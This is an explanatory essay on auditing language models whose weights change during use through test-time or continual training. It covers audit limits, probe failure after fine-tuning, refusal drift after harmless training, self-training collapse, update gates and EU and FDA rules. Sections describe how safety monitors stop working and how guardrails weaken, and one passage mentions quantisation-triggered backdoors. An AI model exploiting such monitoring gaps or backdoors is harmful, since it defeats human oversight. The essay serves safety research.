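Researchers disagree about whether useful AI systems need lasting weight updates. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system that still receives a reward signal in use should never stop learning, because the world contains more situations than any training run can cover, goals change, and the system's own actions change what it will face next. They cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using results as they came in to update its system for matching drivers with passengers. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. They accept that fixed weights are enough when the problem is small enough to solve completely, as with checkers.

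Fan and colleagues also argue that anything kept in the context takes up memory and computation with every answer, whereas an edit to the weights adds nothing to either once it is made. Keeping a record of 10 million tokens in the context would take about 3 terabytes of memory at the earlier figure for a plain 3-billion-parameter Transformer, 40 gigabytes per 128,000 tokens. Designs like Kimi Linear need much less.

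The opposing view, from the essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, is a bet on very long context windows. Context keeps exact details of the kind that TTT-E2E lost in the passkey test. An operator can delete it without retraining anything, and one person's context doesn't change the model for anyone else. The near-perfect ARC scores of 2026 also suggest that a strong model can learn an unfamiliar rule in context, at least for puzzles of a familiar kind.

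The evidence for lasting updates doesn't rebut this argument, because the main comparisons are with the same system before the update. Cursor's figures show that retraining was better than leaving the model alone, but not whether it was better than giving the model a longer record of each programmer's work. The case for changing the weights is strongest when a lesson applies to nearly every request. If most programmers dislike a certain kind of suggestion, training the model once to avoid it takes less computation than including that preference in 400 million prompts a day. A detail that matters to one programmer, such as how a project names its files, is better kept in context, where it is exact and affects nobody else.

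## What does an audit of the released checkpoint still establish?

An audit is a systematic examination of a model's capabilities, behaviour or internals, meant to support claims about how the model will act in use. Auditors usually examine a released checkpoint, assuming that users will run the same weights. With test-time training, the weights start the same but change during use, so how much of the audit still applies depends first on whether the system resets them.

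### With a reset, the system is a fixed function

Call the released weights *W*₀, the update rule *U* and the user's input *x*. Write *f*(*x*; *W*) for the output of a model with weights *W*. A frozen model computes *f*(*x*; *W*₀). A system that trains on each input, answers and then resets computes

*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*; *U*(*W*₀, *x*))

*F* stays the same even though the weights differ from one input to the next. The same input always leads to the same changed weights and the same output (or, if the system samples its answers, the same probabilities). An auditor can therefore give the system inputs and record its outputs, as with a frozen model, and the results will hold for later users.

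This works only if the auditor runs the whole system, with the operator's update rule, learning rate and number of steps. The reset also has to be complete. If momentum from an earlier input remains after the reset, or if the server trains on several customers' inputs in one batch, the output depends on more than *x*.

Without a reset, the weights carry over. If *h* is the history of earlier inputs and *W*ₕ the weights they have produced, the output is

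*f*(*x*; *U*(*W*ₕ, *x*))

A test of the released checkpoint covers only the empty history. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, so even with 100 possible inputs, there are 10²⁰ histories of length ten.

A system that resets only at the end of a session is still a fixed function, but its input is the whole session, so tests of ten-minute sessions give little information about sessions that last a day.

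### Two users ask the same question

The one-weight model from the first section shows how histories matter. It starts at *w* = 3, with a learning rate of 0.05. User A's first input is the example (input 2, answer 10), which raises *w* to 3.8. User B's is (input 2, answer 2), which lowers it to 2.2. Each user then asks for the output on input 5:

| Earlier inputs | Weight | Answer for input 5 |
|---|---|---|
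| None (the released checkpoint) | 3 | 15 |
| A's example | 3.8 | 19 |
| B's example | 2.2 | 11 |
| A's example, then B's | 2.68 | 13.4 |
| B's example, then A's | 3.32 | 16.6 |

Suppose any answer above 18 would be dangerous. The checkpoint gives 15 and passes the audit, but user A gets 19. If both users share one set of weights, the last two rows apply, and the answer depends on which user came first even though the inputs are the same.

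### No number of tests on the frozen weights is enough

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that tests of a frozen model cannot show that it will stay well behaved after a small, harmless update.

The theorem starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each an input and an output that the model must not give for it. A model is aligned if it produces none of these pairs, and robust to a particular training set if it is still aligned after one gradient step of any size on that set. Under mild conditions, for any non-empty list and non-empty training set, an aligned model is not necessarily robust, and no test that looks only at outputs can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries.

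The reason is that different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to the same training step. For example, suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights in turn. The first has weights 2 and 2, and the second has 4 and 1. Both multiply every input by 4, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. After one training step on (input 1, answer 5) with a learning rate of 0.05, the first model's weights become 2.2 and 2.2, so it multiplies by 4.84. The second model's weights become 4.1 and 1.4, so it multiplies by 5.74.

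The theorem shows that this worst case is possible, but ordinary models did much better. Bakman and colleagues trained two standard models for one gradient step on small sets of harmless examples, then measured how safely they answered harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B answered 97.5% of one set of these requests safely before the step and between 97.3% and 98.7% afterwards, depending on the training examples. Mistral-7B went from 85.2% to between 78.6% and 85.1%. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normally trained models are commonly this fragile.

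The theorem also does not rule out testing the updated model. If auditors can apply a particular update and then run the tests, they learn how the model behaves after that update, but not after others.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) defines what a general guarantee would require. It scores a property, such as the error rate on a task, so that lower is better. An update rule is safe if the average score stays below a fixed limit for every possible training set. This includes the empty training set, so the unmodified model must also pass. An audit of the checkpoint tests only that case.

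### Tests too short to trigger an update

Even when a system resets after every input, an audit can fail to trigger any updates. TTT-E2E takes its first gradient step only after 1,000 tokens. Many safety tests consist of a sentence or two and a short answer, so they run entirely on *W*₀.

Such a test leaves out most of what distinguishes the model. Tandon and colleagues found that the same architecture trained without updates had a loss of 2.825, compared with 2.827 for an ordinary Transformer. Nearly all of the method's advantage therefore comes from the updates and from starting weights trained for them.

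A test can also trigger several updates and still stop too early. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, let TTT-E2E models train on their own writing. Over the first 16,000 tokens, the limit of earlier tests, these models predicted real text about as well as models that discarded the updates. The damage from the updates became clear only in much longer runs.

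Layers that update after every token, such as those in Kimi K3, don't have the first problem, because even a one-line prompt changes their fast weights. But testing with a short prompt still shows little about the state of those weights after a very long text.

### What the same checkpoint can do with training

An audit that has to show a model can't do something dangerous is only as reliable as the testers' effort to bring the ability out. On ARC puzzles, for example, testing only the frozen weights would have missed most of what small models could do after training on each puzzle.

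Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call this problem "elicitation failure". They argue that testing before release will increasingly underestimate what a model can be made to do, because users can add tools, computation or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. These additions cost far less than training a new model, and a developer can't anticipate all of them.

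The problem affects only findings that the frozen checkpoint can't do something, because someone else may still succeed by training it on the task. If the frozen checkpoint can do something, anyone who runs it without updates can get the same result.

For a commercial service, the auditor can at least test the model with the operator's update rule. But an open-weight model has no single update rule, because anyone who downloads it can choose one. For example, nobody could have predicted the TTT-Discover results from a test of gpt-oss-120b that kept its weights fixed.

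### Probes fitted to the old weights

Auditors with access to a model's internals often use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to estimate something about the input or the answer, such as whether a request is harmful. An auditor fits the probe to activations from one set of weights, so a change in the weights may make the probe's estimates wrong.

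The most direct test so far covers ordinary fine-tuning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, froze the probes and then changed the models. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

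| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 (%) | AUC ended below 0.70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights less precisely | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9 | 0 |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| LoRA on less precise weights | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Duan counts a probe as unusable if its AUC is below 0.70, and fine-tuning made about one in seven unusable. The damage also depended on what the probe was for. Across all the changes, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar but harmless ones.

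A small fall in AUC can still matter in practice. The median AUC of probes for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by 10 percentage points.

The information usually survived, but it had moved to a direction that the old probes did not measure. New probes that Duan fitted to the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy.

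Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reached a more reassuring result. He fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one trained to chat and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If the direction turns by 30 degrees, the old probe still picks up cos 30°, or about 87%, of the gap between safe and unsafe requests, which helps explain why the probes could still work.

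The two results conflict less than they seem. Tsatsos fitted his probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that use the same alarming words, and Duan used it for the 8% group, his most stable. But an easy dataset is only part of the explanation, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest and found that probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after brief fine-tuning on refusals.

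The positions a probe reads may also matter. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred from base models to their finished versions with little loss when they read the positions of the text itself. At the last position, where the answer forms, even probes fitted to the finished model did worse in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. Duan's probes read the last position of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight positions.

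Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on a model that uses test-time training, but the model's design allows some predictions. In the 24-layer TTT-E2E model, only the last six layers contain weights that change. For any given text, the first 18 layers compute exactly what they computed during the audit, so a probe there still gives the same reading, but it can't detect anything the updates have changed. A probe in the last six layers could detect those changes but might misread them.

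TTT layers are different because they update whenever the model runs. An auditor who fits a probe to such a model is therefore using activations from many different fast weights. But the auditor still doesn't know how the probe performs after the model has processed a text much longer than the ones used in the audit.

Probes can also raise false alarms. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and measured an internal signal meant to track power-seeking. Training on correct advice shifted the signal, and making all the advice harmful shifted it further by about half as much. Yet the model trained on correct advice did not behave in a more self-interested way.

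### Drift after harmless training

A model's behaviour can change without anyone intending it. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 ordinary training examples, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight more languages. They then fine-tuned six small models on each language and measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests.

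Fine-tuning made the models comply with more unsafe requests in some cases and fewer in others. Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on the Portuguese examples, complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before. After fine-tuning in a language other than English, it generally complied with fewer in English. Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English whichever language it was fine-tuned on. Changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in compliance, so a model's compliance may have changed even if it still scores well on ordinary tests. Hawkins and colleagues used a fairly aggressive training setting, but a gentler one also changed compliance.

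Kaplan found a similar side effect after training on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests, and Qwen3.5-9B refused 31 points fewer with its written reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, which could be due to chance. Kaplan treats these figures as exploratory. The test had 35 requests and could reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more in the two clearer cases.

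Written reasoning can also hide a change in the weights. After Qwen was trained on medical answers of which 75% were subtly harmful, it behaved about as well with reasoning on as it did after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the acceptable answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often. Even an auditor who tests the updated model can miss the change by testing only with reasoning on.

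*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that refusal behaviour can weaken after test-time training even without harmful training examples, though it weakens less in larger models.

The amount of training probably matters a lot. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and Kaplan on 6,000, while the ordinary models that barely changed in Bakman and colleagues' experiment were trained for a single step. A system that makes a few updates on one document and then resets is closer to the single step, while one that keeps its updates for months is closer to the fine-tuning runs, except that nobody has selected its training data.

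### A model that trains on its own writing

Luo and colleagues made the clearest measurements of drift in a test-time-trained language model. They gave TTT-E2E models 8,000 tokens of a real book, then had them write until the text reached 128,000 tokens. One version kept the weight update from each chunk it wrote, while the control wrote and read its own text in the same way but discarded those updates. At intervals, the researchers measured how well each version predicted later passages of the real book, then restored the state it had before the measurement so that the test did not change the model.

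| Model | Extra rise in loss from keeping the updates | Equivalent effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3.01 | 20 times higher |
| 760 million parameters | 6.00 | About 400 times higher |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.40 | 1.5 times higher |

The largest model suffered least, but the middle one suffered most, so three sizes don't establish a trend.

The damage comes from a loop in which each update changes the text that the next update will use, not from training on generated text alone. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the text and a separate copy learned from it, more than 98% of the damage disappeared at the two smaller sizes. With the loop in place, the 125-million-parameter model was writing almost nothing but repetition by the end. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B produced the same failure at one learning rate, although training on real text at that rate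 improved the model's predictions.

Regular input of outside text reduced the harm. In runs of 105 generated chunks, replacing 21 evenly spaced chunks with real text left about 7% of the harm. Replacing 33 left 6% when they were evenly spaced, but about 60% when they came in bursts. A chat in which the user writes often may therefore be safer than an agent that works alone for hours, and an audit based on chats could miss that difference.

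These figures measure how well the model predicts books. A model that has become this bad at prediction will probably behave differently in other ways too, but the experiment did not measure refusals or honesty.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related failure in models trained on majority votes among their own answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's majority answers gradually lost accuracy unless the system kept returning to problems the model had already mastered. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed on a harder set as its wrong answers reinforced themselves.

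### Is this any different from a long prompt?

A sceptic could reply that this problem isn't new, because a frozen model's behaviour also depends on everything in its context, and auditors test only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models in conversations of about 100 turns and found that the share of safe responses fell as the conversations went on, even though the weights didn't change. Dherin and colleagues showed that a prompt has the same effect on a given token as a weight change. Chat assistants already keep notes about their users and add them to later conversations, so earlier conversations also affect their behaviour.

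For a system that fully resets before every input, this reply is largely right, because *F*, like a frozen model, is a fixed function of the prompt. An audit that runs the whole system has the same kind of gaps as any other audit.

The reply is weaker when updates persist. Practical audits are always incomplete, but everything a frozen model will do with a long prompt is already part of *f*(*x*; *W*₀), so an auditor with unlimited time could find it by testing. According to the theorem from Bakman and colleagues, even testing *W*₀ on every possible prompt would not reveal what the model does after an update.

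Luo and colleagues also measured how much updating the weights adds to the effect of reading the same text. They saved a badly degraded text that one model had written and gave it to a model adapted on different books. That model processed the text twice from the same starting point, first without updating its weights and then with updates. At 125 million parameters, reading alone raised the loss on real text by 1.606 compared with a control, and reading with updates raised it by 3.874. Reading alone therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the harm, and the updates account for the rest. At 3 billion parameters, the updates added only 0.193 to the loss, but the effect was still clear.

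Kaplan's results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. He put 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's prompt, written as though the model had given the answers itself. The model's answers about self-interest shifted by less than one percentage point, whereas training on 6,000 harmful answers shifted them by 12. But the training used 60 times as many examples, and he ran the prompt test only with reasoning on, a setting that also hid much of the effect of training. The prompt did make the model run out of tokens more often before it answered.

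Whether updates persist makes the biggest practical difference. If a frozen model gives a strange answer, an investigator with the checkpoint and the full prompt, including any stored notes, can run it again and look for what caused the answer. If the model has kept its updates, the investigator also needs every earlier input from everyone who shared the weights, in order. In the two-user example, user B gets 11 if nobody else has used the model and 13.4 if user A used it first, even though B's own inputs are identical.

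## How can a model that keeps changing be audited?

A test of the released checkpoint gives limited information about a model that has since trained on its users' text. An operator can make up for this by proving that the changes are gone before the next user arrives, keeping enough records to rebuild the changed weights, testing each change before using it, or limiting in advance what a change can do.

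### Resets and fingerprints

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and in practice two different files never share one. If an auditor publishes the fingerprint of the checkpoint it tested, anyone can check whether their copy is the same file. In the self-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues, comparing fingerprints would have shown that a withdrawn edit was still on disk.

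Test-time training changes the running copy of the model and may never change the file on disk, so checking the file may not reveal the changes. To verify that the running copy has been reset, an operator has to fingerprint everything that can affect the next update, including the fast weights, the optimiser's record of recent gradients and any stored examples, and compare the result with the starting state. The 3-billion-parameter TTT-E2E model has about 1.29 gigabytes of fast weights per text, so fingerprinting them at one gigabyte per second would take more than a second for each text. Checking a random sample of resets would take much less time.

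An auditor without access to the server can send a question to a fresh copy of the model, send unrelated text, wait for the weights to reset, and then send the same question again. Different answers suggest that the reset was incomplete, if the system normally gives the same answer to the same input. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the reset was complete, because any leftover change might only affect other questions.

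A verified reset lets an audit of the whole system apply to later users, but it erases whatever the model learned. The reliability of the evidence also depends on who produces it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) notes that hashes in its own system can't expose a dishonest operator who controls both the file and the recorded hash. It suggests authenticated logs or confirmation by an outside party.

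### Rebuilding the weights behind an answer

If the changes persist, an investigator auditing a particular answer needs the weights that produced it. Saving a copy after every update takes a lot of space, so an operator can instead log what went into each update and rerun the updates from an earlier checkpoint to recreate the weights.

X describes a logging system for deleting people's data from language models. For every small batch of training text, the system logs the identity and order of the examples, the random seed, the learning rate and the optimiser step. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Replaying the log reproduced all 2,775,208,960 stored values exactly, along with the optimiser's state. The replay took 3,192 seconds, and the original training run took 3,183.

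The log takes about 200 bytes per batch, not counting the text, which adds roughly 4 bytes per token. If an operator kept the same kind of log for TTT-E2E, which updates every 1,000 tokens, the log and text for 128,000 tokens would take about half a megabyte. Saving the 3-billion-parameter model's fast weights after each of the 128 updates would take 165 gigabytes. Storing the log and text is therefore a minor problem, and the main burden is the computation needed to replay the updates. Occasional checkpoints reduce that computation, because a replay only has to start from the last checkpoint before the answer in question.

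Exact replay is harder on ordinary hardware because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics chip splits long sums among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time, and training can amplify the small differences. X avoided this by using one chip, fixed software versions and slower deterministic operations. He did not test training across several chips, which is how developers train large models. In another project, described below, the same code and seed gave results 2.9 percentage points apart on two graphics cards.

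An operator who can't guarantee exact replay needs to save the weights more often. An approximate replay may still show roughly how the model behaved, but it can't prove that the model gave a disputed answer.

The same records help when someone asks an operator to delete their data. Subtracting the change made by that user's text leaves some of its influence behind, because later updates depended on that change, as in the two-entry memory. To remove the influence completely, the operator has to replay the updates without the text.

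Such a replay can take a lot of computation. Deleting a single example from a random point in a run means repeating half the run on average, and deleting 20 scattered examples means repeating about 95% of it. Deletion also conflicts with auditing, because once a user's text is gone, investigators can no longer use the log to rebuild the weights that the text helped produce or to reproduce the answers those weights gave.

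### Testing each update before using it

Logs help explain a bad answer after a user has received it. An acceptance gate is meant to prevent bad answers by testing the updated model and putting it into service only if it passes. Because the gate tests the new weights, it avoids the problem that Bakman and colleagues proved for tests of the old ones.

A gate that decides whether to accept model updates can also fail by being too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, September 2026) describes a gate that appears perfectly safe because it rejects every update. The gate compares the old and new versions of a model on the same test cases. To pass, the new version must be better at the new task and at most five percentage points worse at each old one, both with statistical confidence. The total chance of ever accepting an update that breaks these rules must stay below 5%.

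The gate needs many test cases because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that allows for results that vary as widely as the scoring permits. With three comparisons, each requires 4,229 cases. Both versions have to run every case, so the total is 25,374 trials. An operator who can run only 20,000 will therefore reject every update, even one that changes no result on the old tasks.

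Ma and Wu's alternative counts only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. If both versions get the same result on every case from an old task, 117 cases are enough to rule out a loss of more than five points, though proving an improvement on the new task can take more cases.

They tried both gates in a simulation where a controller learns to push ten objects, one after another. These are the results with 2,000 trials available per update:

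| Method | Updates adopted (%) | Opportunities missed (%) | Final success rate (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 100 | 31.4 | 0 |
| Gate using Hoeffding's formula | 0 | 100 | 31.4 | 0 |
| Gate counting disagreements | 37.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning, no gate | 100 | 99.4 | 28.1 | 79.9 |
| Training that repeats old examples, no gate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

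A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one proposed update met the requirements but the system adopted none that did. The gate that accepts nothing scores as well on forgetting as the best method in the table. An auditor should therefore check how many good updates a gate rejected as well as how many bad ones it accepted.

The simulation has one action per attempt and no language model, so its percentages won't apply to a chatbot. The best method had no gate, so the results don't support gates in general either. About 6% of that method's updates broke the requirements, all because they improved the new task too little.

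The version that an update is compared with also matters. Suppose a model's success rate on an old task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. A gate that always compares with the original model measures a loss of only four points and accepts the last update. The checks in Fan and colleagues' experiment had this weakness, since they compared every edit with the original model. Ma and Wu's gate instead makes a new version the reference once that version has been shown to be at least as good.

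A gate that can detect a five-point loss will usually miss rare failures. To be 95% confident that a dangerous answer occurs less than once in 10,000 requests, an operator needs to run about 30,000 tests and get no dangerous answers. Cursor Tab, which has a new version every two hours or less, would have to repeat these tests at least 12 times a day. For a model that trains on each document before answering, a gate would require hundreds of tests before every answer.

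Lyft tested its learning method rather than each update. According to Behdin and colleagues, the company ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems over time, before using its self-updating matching system worldwide. Such experiments show that the method worked under the trial's conditions, but they don't test the weights it produces a year later.

### Proving that no update can break a limit

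Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update in a way that covers every possible training set, and they also built a method that meets this definition for small models. The method searches for a range for each weight so that any combination of weights within the ranges keeps the error rate on a test set below a chosen limit. Training can then proceed as usual, as long as any weight that leaves its range is moved back to the nearest allowed value.

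In the example of two users sharing a one-weight model, an answer above 18 to the input 5 is dangerous, so the weight has to stay at or below 3.6. User A's training step would raise it to 3.8. The system would then reduce it to 3.6, so the answer would be 18 instead of 19, and nothing A typed could raise it further. However, the model would learn less from A's example. It would return 7.2 for that example instead of 7.6, and the right answer is 10.

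A real network has too many combinations of weights to try, so the method calculates with ranges. If a weight lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and the input is 2, the output must lie between 5.8 and 6.2. The method passes these ranges through the network layer by layer, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. The calculated range always contains the true range, so the guarantee holds, but it can be much wider. For example, if a number between 0.9 and 1.1 reaches a later layer by two routes and the layer subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

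This excess grows with the depth and width of the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network may end up almost frozen.

The experiments were correspondingly small. One used a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, and another used ResNet18, an image classifier, but let only its final layer change after the first task. The language experiments covered hate speech and the sentiment of posts in several languages. They used large companies' models to turn each text into a list of numbers, then certified only a single-layer classifier that took those numbers as input, so no experiment certified a change inside a language model.

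For these classifiers, the method could guarantee a useful minimum accuracy on the original task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the margins conservative, meaning actual accuracy can be well above the guaranteed minimum. The ranges can also be too narrow for the model to learn a new task. In one digit test, accuracy on the second task was 20% with the basic method. It rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free, but an operator rarely knows what tasks its users will bring next.

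The guarantee also depends on the size and contents of the test set. For 95% confidence, an operator has to subtract about four percentage points from the certified accuracy to allow for chance if the test set has 1,000 examples, and about one point if it has 10,000. A model could keep its certified accuracy on the test set while becoming worse at refusing a kind of harmful request that the set doesn't contain.

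### In-Cell Learning: changes inside the rounding gaps

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits the weights while training a released model further, so that the released file can be recovered exactly from the changed weights.

Developers often release models in a 4-bit format, which rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and stores that level's number, called a code. Each block of 64 weights also has a scale, which is the size of its largest weight. To run the model, the software multiplies each level by its block's scale. A range of values rounds to each level, so training can move a weight within that range without changing its code.

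In a block whose scale is 1.00, the boundary between the top two codes is at 0.8615, so a weight of 1.00 has the top code, 15. If training moves the weight to 0.87, it still rounds to code 15, so someone who has only the changed weight and the original scale can recover the code in the released file.

Rounding has to use the original scale, because recalculating the scale can change the codes of weights that training never touched. Suppose another weight in the block was 0.80 before rounding, which gives it code 14. If someone recalculates the scale after the first weight has moved, the scale becomes 0.87. Dividing 0.80 by 0.87 gives 0.92, which is above the boundary, so the second weight now gets code 15. A fingerprint also has to cover the scales as well as the codes, because changing the scales produces a different model with the same codes.

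The method, CellFill, calculates each changed weight as

*w* = *a* + *M* tanh(*z*)

where *a* is the released value, *M* is the distance to the nearer edge of the interval, less a small safety margin, and *z* is what training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training should push a weight over the edge. In the example, *M* is about 0.136, and a tanh value of −0.96 moves the weight from 1.00 to 0.87. A small matrix product, like the one in a LoRA adapter, supplies the *z* values for a whole layer. The operator stores the update in a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and can undo the update by removing that file.

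To test repeated updates, Liu, Lu and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B six sets of 500 invented facts about people, one set after another. In one version, half the training material for each new set came from the earlier sets, which they call rehearsal:

| Training | Share of the first set's learning kept after five more sets (%) | Recall of all 3,000 facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets in sequence, no rehearsal | 19.3 | 12.6 |
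| Six sets in sequence, with rehearsal | 84.8 | 31.0 |
| All facts at once | – | 61.2 |

The first column is relative to what the model learned initially, which was 54.8% of the first set. With rehearsal, the model still recalled about 46% of those facts at the end, but it learned only 18.5% of the new facts in the sixth set. Each result comes from a single run. In both six-step runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion crossed its boundary at the last step, so the recovery was not quite exact.

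Each update uses up some of the space in the intervals. An operator can restore the space by rounding the changed weights to new codes, but this creates a different file. In a separate six-set run, the two roundings changed 21% and 26% of the codes.

The main limit for an audit is that the reference version's test results do not carry over to the updated model, even though the reference version survives. Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their measurements support it. After an 8-billion-parameter model learned its first set of facts, its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from 67.7% to 59.5%. Its score on a set of easy science questions barely changed. Every code was still recoverable, so an auditor who checked only the codes would have missed the HellaSwag drop.

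A harmful update would pass the same check. Attackers have already used rounding gaps to make models whose behavior changes when their weights are rounded from full precision to 4 bits.

An ordinary adapter kept in its own file also leaves the released model intact and is just as easy to remove. In-Cell Learning adds a limit on how far each weight can move and a way to confirm which release a set of changed weights came from. This is useful for a company that has to return thousands of devices to a known version. An auditor still has to test the updated model to find out how it behaves.

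### How the EU AI Act treats systems that continue to learn

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, includes systems that adapt after deployment in its definition of an AI system. Recital 12 describes this adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The Act's detailed rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

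Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that either affects compliance and was not foreseen in the first assessment, or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to explain how the system will stay compliant. Article 15(4) also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

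The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must determine changes in advance. A provider whose model learns from users can't know the future weights, but it can document the update rule, the tests each update must pass and the limits on performance. It seems reasonable to read Article 43(4) as accepting this, though that is an interpretation. The definition of a substantial modification also concerns the system and its compliance, not whether a file is unchanged, so being able to recover the original codes through In-Cell Learning would probably not settle whether such a modification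 had occurred.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

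The FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

- **A description of the modifications**, including whether they happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the criteria for accepting each change.
- **An impact assessment** of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

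The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for updates in advance, but the evidence for each change comes from tests after retraining. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the FDA as allowing planned updates only if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe, which makes the approach sound closer to a mathematical certificate than it is. In practice, the modification protocol is an acceptance gate that each update has to pass, so its test sets must be large enough to detect harm without rejecting every improvement.

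### Does a change that lasts for one input count?

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance mentions weight changes that disappear after one input, so what follows is interpretation.

If the provider had the system assessed with test-time training switched on and a full reset after each input, the weight changes probably don't count as modifications under either set of rules, because they are part of how the approved product works. The reset also means that later users get the system that the assessors tested.

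Adding test-time training to a product that regulators or assessors saw only with fixed weights is itself a change to the product, even if every later weight change lasts only seconds. Under the AI Act, it could be a substantial modification if it affects compliance. If a customer made the change, Article 25 could then give that customer the legal duties of a provider. Under the FDA's rules, the manufacturer would have to ask whether the addition could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and whether an approved plan covers it.

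It is less clear whether a system that resets "continues to learn" in the AI Act's sense. A literal reading of recital 12 could cover all models with delta-rule layers, such as Kimi K3, because some of their weights change with every token. The concern about outputs becoming later inputs applies more clearly to persistent changes, but it also applies to a long session in which a model trains on its own writing, which caused the damage that Luo and colleagues measured. Under either reading, a cautious provider would document the updates and test long sessions.

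### Monitoring after deployment

No test will catch every change, because nobody knows in advance what users will give the model to learn from. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning could become unsafe because users deliberately feed it harmful data, or because new training accidentally erases its safety training. They suggest monitoring the model after deployment, but add that much depends on how developers implement continual learning. Article 72 of the AI Act requires post-deployment monitoring for high-risk systems, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes it.

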